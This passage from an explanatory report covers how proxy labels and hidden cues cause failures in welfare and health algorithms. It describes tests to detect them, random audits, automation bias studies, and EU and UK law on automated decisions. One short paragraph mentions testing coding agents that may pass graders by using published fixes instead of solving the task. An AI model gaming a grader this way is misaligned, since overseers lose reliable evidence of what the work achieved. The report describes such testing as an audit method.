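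Like the cost label and the fraud records, the average income used in Robodebt was a bad proxy, in this case for fortnightly income. But the system did exactly what officials had told it to do. The same is true of the Dutch all-or-nothing rule on childcare benefit. Testing a model for hidden cues would not have prevented either failure, because the fault in each case was in a rule that officials already knew about.

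## How such routes can be found, and who must look for them

Officials wrote down the Robodebt rule, but nobody writes down a route that an AI system learns, so someone has to test for it. Researchers, journalists and agencies have used six kinds of test, and each misses something that another can detect.

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying the model at a new site | Any cue whose link to the label changes between sites | Cues that work at both sites, and labels with the same fault at both | Labelled cases from a second organisation |
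| Removing or swapping a suspected cue | Whether that cue changes the score | Cues nobody suspected | Access to the model |
| Checking the score against another measure of the goal | A label that stands for the wrong thing | Faults that both measures share | Collecting or linking a second set of records |
| Investigating a random sample | Cases the model did not flag | Which cue caused the errors | Checks on many blameless people |
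| Inspecting the model's internals | Information the designers did not know the model held | Whether the model uses that information | Specialist staff and access to the model |
| Randomised trial in use | Whether people do better with the model | Why they do better or worse | Many participants and months or years of follow-up |

Testing the model at a new site is a good first check because the team does not have to guess which cue the model uses. This test would not have exposed the fault in the cost label used by the American care programme, because another hospital's bills would probably have had the same fault.

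Swapping a cue gives the clearest evidence of whether it affects the model's output, and takes little computing. Cutting off the sepsis model's data at the point when doctors acted was a cruder version of this test, because it removed many inputs at once. Getting access to the model is usually the difficult part.

Methods that inspect a network's internals can disagree. Cajas and colleagues planted shortcuts of known strength in artificial data and ran 12 detection methods on them. When the shortcut separated two groups by at least half a standard deviation, seven or eight methods flagged a shortcut. At a fifth of a standard deviation, only five did, and three of the methods are prone to false alarms. Requiring at least seven methods to flag a shortcut eliminated false alarms but would have missed the weaker shortcut.

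A trial must be larger when the outcome it measures is rare. The Cleveland sepsis trial, for example, was too small to show whether the alarm saved lives. A trial also needs a comparison group, which Amsterdam's live pilot may have lacked.

Similar tests work on coding agents. Gui removed a suspected cue by deleting the published fixes, and Hu and colleagues kept a strict grader in reserve, which served as a second measure of the goal.

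### Investigating people at random

If a hospital's alarm misses a patient with sepsis, the illness usually appears in the records later. A welfare agency has no such record of the violations its model misses, and only a random sample, of the six tests, can reveal them.

The agency draws names by lottery from the people the model did not flag. It mixes their files with flagged ones, hides which are which, and has the same staff apply the same checks to all of them. To estimate what share have broken a rule, it needs about

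n = z² × p × (1 − p) / d²

investigations. Here p is a rough guess at the share, d is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence.

In an invented example close to Rotterdam's figures, 30,000 people receive welfare and the model flags 3,000 of them. The agency guesses that 20% of the other 27,000 have broken a rule and wants to measure the true share to within 3 percentage points. It needs 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.03², or about 683 investigations.

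Suppose the agency finds 137 violations, or 20%. That implies about 5,400 violations (roughly 4,600 to 6,200) among the unflagged people. If 30% of the flagged people have also broken a rule, the model has found 900 of about 6,300 violations, or one in seven. Choosing people at random for the same 3,000 investigations would have found one in ten. The agency could not have calculated either figure from its flagged cases alone.

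Other questions need different numbers. The last two rows assume an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| What the agency wants to know | Investigations needed |
|---|---|
| The share of violations, to within 5 points | 246 |
| The share of violations, to within 3 points | 683 |
| Whether two groups differ, if the true shares are 20% and 30% | About 290 in each group |
| Whether two groups differ, if the true shares are 20% and 25% | About 1,090 in each group |

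Small groups need separate samples. A group that makes up 5% of recipients would have about 34 people in the sample of 683 and a margin of error of 13 points either way. The agency can draw extra people from the group and give each of them less weight in the overall estimate.

The burden of random checks falls mainly on the 546 people in the sample who have done nothing wrong. At Rotterdam's rate of investigation, 683 checks would have taken up half to two thirds of a year's work. An agency can reduce the burden by accepting a wider margin of error, or by checking records it already holds before asking for documents or visiting anyone. The results also give the agency better training data, because the old model did not select the cases.

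Random selection does not correct bias in the investigators' judgement. If they search migrants' papers more thoroughly, they will find more violations among migrants even in a random sample. A fixed checklist helps, as does having a second person judge some of the files without seeing names.

### What a human reviewer can catch

Agencies often rely on a person to correct the model, but people tend to accept a computer's suggestions and overlook what it doesn't flag. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students watched gauges during a simulated flying task. When the computer aid failed to flag an event, students who had the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events.

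Experts are also susceptible to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
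| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion. This was a small laboratory test, and the Swedish screening trial shows that radiologists can still do well with software when most of its suggestions are good.

Studies of officials have more mixed results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants in total. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person's group. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which was conducted with civil servants soon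 after the childcare scandal, perhaps because the scandal had made them more careful.

Reviewers do better when they have evidence the model lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied an American child welfare hotline where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. Call workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's history. An official who sees only a flag and the inputs behind it has little basis for contradicting the model.

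A reviewer sees one case at a time, so cannot notice that a model flags one group twice as often as another. Reviewers also don't usually see the people the model ranked low. An agency can measure its reviewers' errors by planting files with known answers among the real ones. Britain's benefits department does something similar by mixing in low-risk requests, but it has not published the results.

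### What the EU's AI Act will require

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim them. A system that produces fraud scores counts as high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission gives the example of a system that flags benefit applications for investigation, which counts because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

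Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), an amending regulation, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which include much of the software that reads X-rays. Systems for public authorities that are already in use when the duties begin have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late.

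Once the duties apply, developers must document what they assume their data measure, what the system is designed to optimise, why its performance measures are appropriate, and which unintended outcomes are foreseeable. They must also test the system before use against measures chosen in advance. Public bodies must assess a system's effect on people's rights before first using it, then monitor it, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

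This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a search for an unintended route. A developer who has to write "we assume that cost measures need" must at least consider whether that is true. But the Act does not require a swap test, a second measure of the goal or a random sample, and it limits the initial risk analysis to known and reasonably foreseeable risks. Developers also define the system's purpose, and the American care model passes if that purpose is to predict next year's spending but fails if it is to find the sickest patients. Developers of benefit systems check their own compliance, so a city that builds its own model would judge its own work.

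The duty to look for unequal results is more explicit. Developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The 2026 amendments also allow more organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. Human reviewers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, but nobody has to measure how often they accept a wrong flag.

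The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging would therefore have fallen outside it.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers both hand-written and learned rules. Article 22 concerns decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), by AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban on exclusively automated decisions, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

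The EU's Court of Justice widened the ban in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. An organisation therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign the refusal. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score, although a court would have to decide whether selection for an investigation affects a person significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

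In February 2025 the court ruled on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit assessment had led a phone company to refuse a customer a contract. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough. One way to explain a score is to tell the person how different data would have changed it. This is a swap test on a single case, and it could expose an unintended route if enough people asked for explanations and compared them. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

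In February 2020, a Dutch court struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to find possible benefit fraud. The court ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life under human rights law, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The judges did not have to show that the model used a bad cue.

Article 22 of the GDPR does not require anyone to look for unintended routes or unequal results. Other parts of the GDPR require organisations to assess the risks of extensive profiling in advance and to process data fairly, but they do not specify how to test for such routes or results. The Dutch data protection authority used the principle of fair processing against the childcare benefit model.

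The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft from the member states dropped the change to the article's structure. The governments agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They must still negotiate with the European Parliament, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the existing article remains in force.

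### Britain's more permissive rules

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, on automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive framework that relies on safeguards. According to Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the main restriction now covers only significant decisions that use special category data. That category includes health and ethnicity but not nationality or age.

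For other significant decisions, an organisation may rely on automation alone if it informs people and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. These rules apply only where no human is meaningfully involved. They probably do not cover refusals of Universal Credit advances, because an official reviews each request that the model refers. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it.

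The Act does not require a search for unintended routes or a comparison of results between groups. The duty to compare results comes from equality law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Public bodies must therefore investigate possible discrimination, but they could meet that duty with a model that makes the same mistakes for every group. A department can also complete a government transparency record without testing for hidden cues.

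### Appeal, explanation and compensation

Under the AI Act, a person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The 2026 amendments postponed the duties on developers and users but, as worded, did not postpone this right. The right's status is uncertain because the rules that define a high-risk system have not yet started to apply. Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can also complain to a supervisory authority. In Britain, organisations have had to run a procedure for data protection complaints since 19 June 2026, according to the *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) from the ICO, the privacy regulator.

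The GDPR gives victims a right to compensation for both financial and emotional harm, but the AI Act does not. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR is not enough without proof of damage, though the damage need not be serious. A parent who lost a home could prove damage more easily than one who lost an hour to a needless interview. The Dutch parents received most of their money through a special state scheme.

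These rights mainly help people who know that a decision has gone against them. A patient like Ben, in the care programme example, has no decision to appeal. In such cases, only a test of the whole system is likely to reveal the error.

### The case for stricter duties and the case against

Supporters of stricter duties can cite Rotterdam's unused bias test as evidence that voluntary checks may not happen. People who apply for benefits also cannot choose another provider, and they seldom have the money or information to challenge a score. Campaigners therefore want to keep the existing legal limits. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions.

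Opponents argue that legal duties can block or delay tools that help people. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that companies and member states warned that the standards they needed to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act were not ready. Delaying the AI support in Swedish breast screening by a year, for example, would have meant missed cancers. Rules that are strict only for models may also push agencies back to biased human selection, which Amsterdam returned to when it dropped its model.

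The second argument is a good reason to test caseworkers and written rules as well, but a weak reason to exempt models. The first argument applies more to paperwork and lengthy approval than to the tests themselves. A swap test needs only the model and a copy of the data. A random sample of 246 is a heavy burden for a small town that investigates 300 people a year, but not for a department that pays 1.4 million advances. If the duty grew with the number of people scored and the harm a wrong flag can do, small projects would avoid most of the burden.
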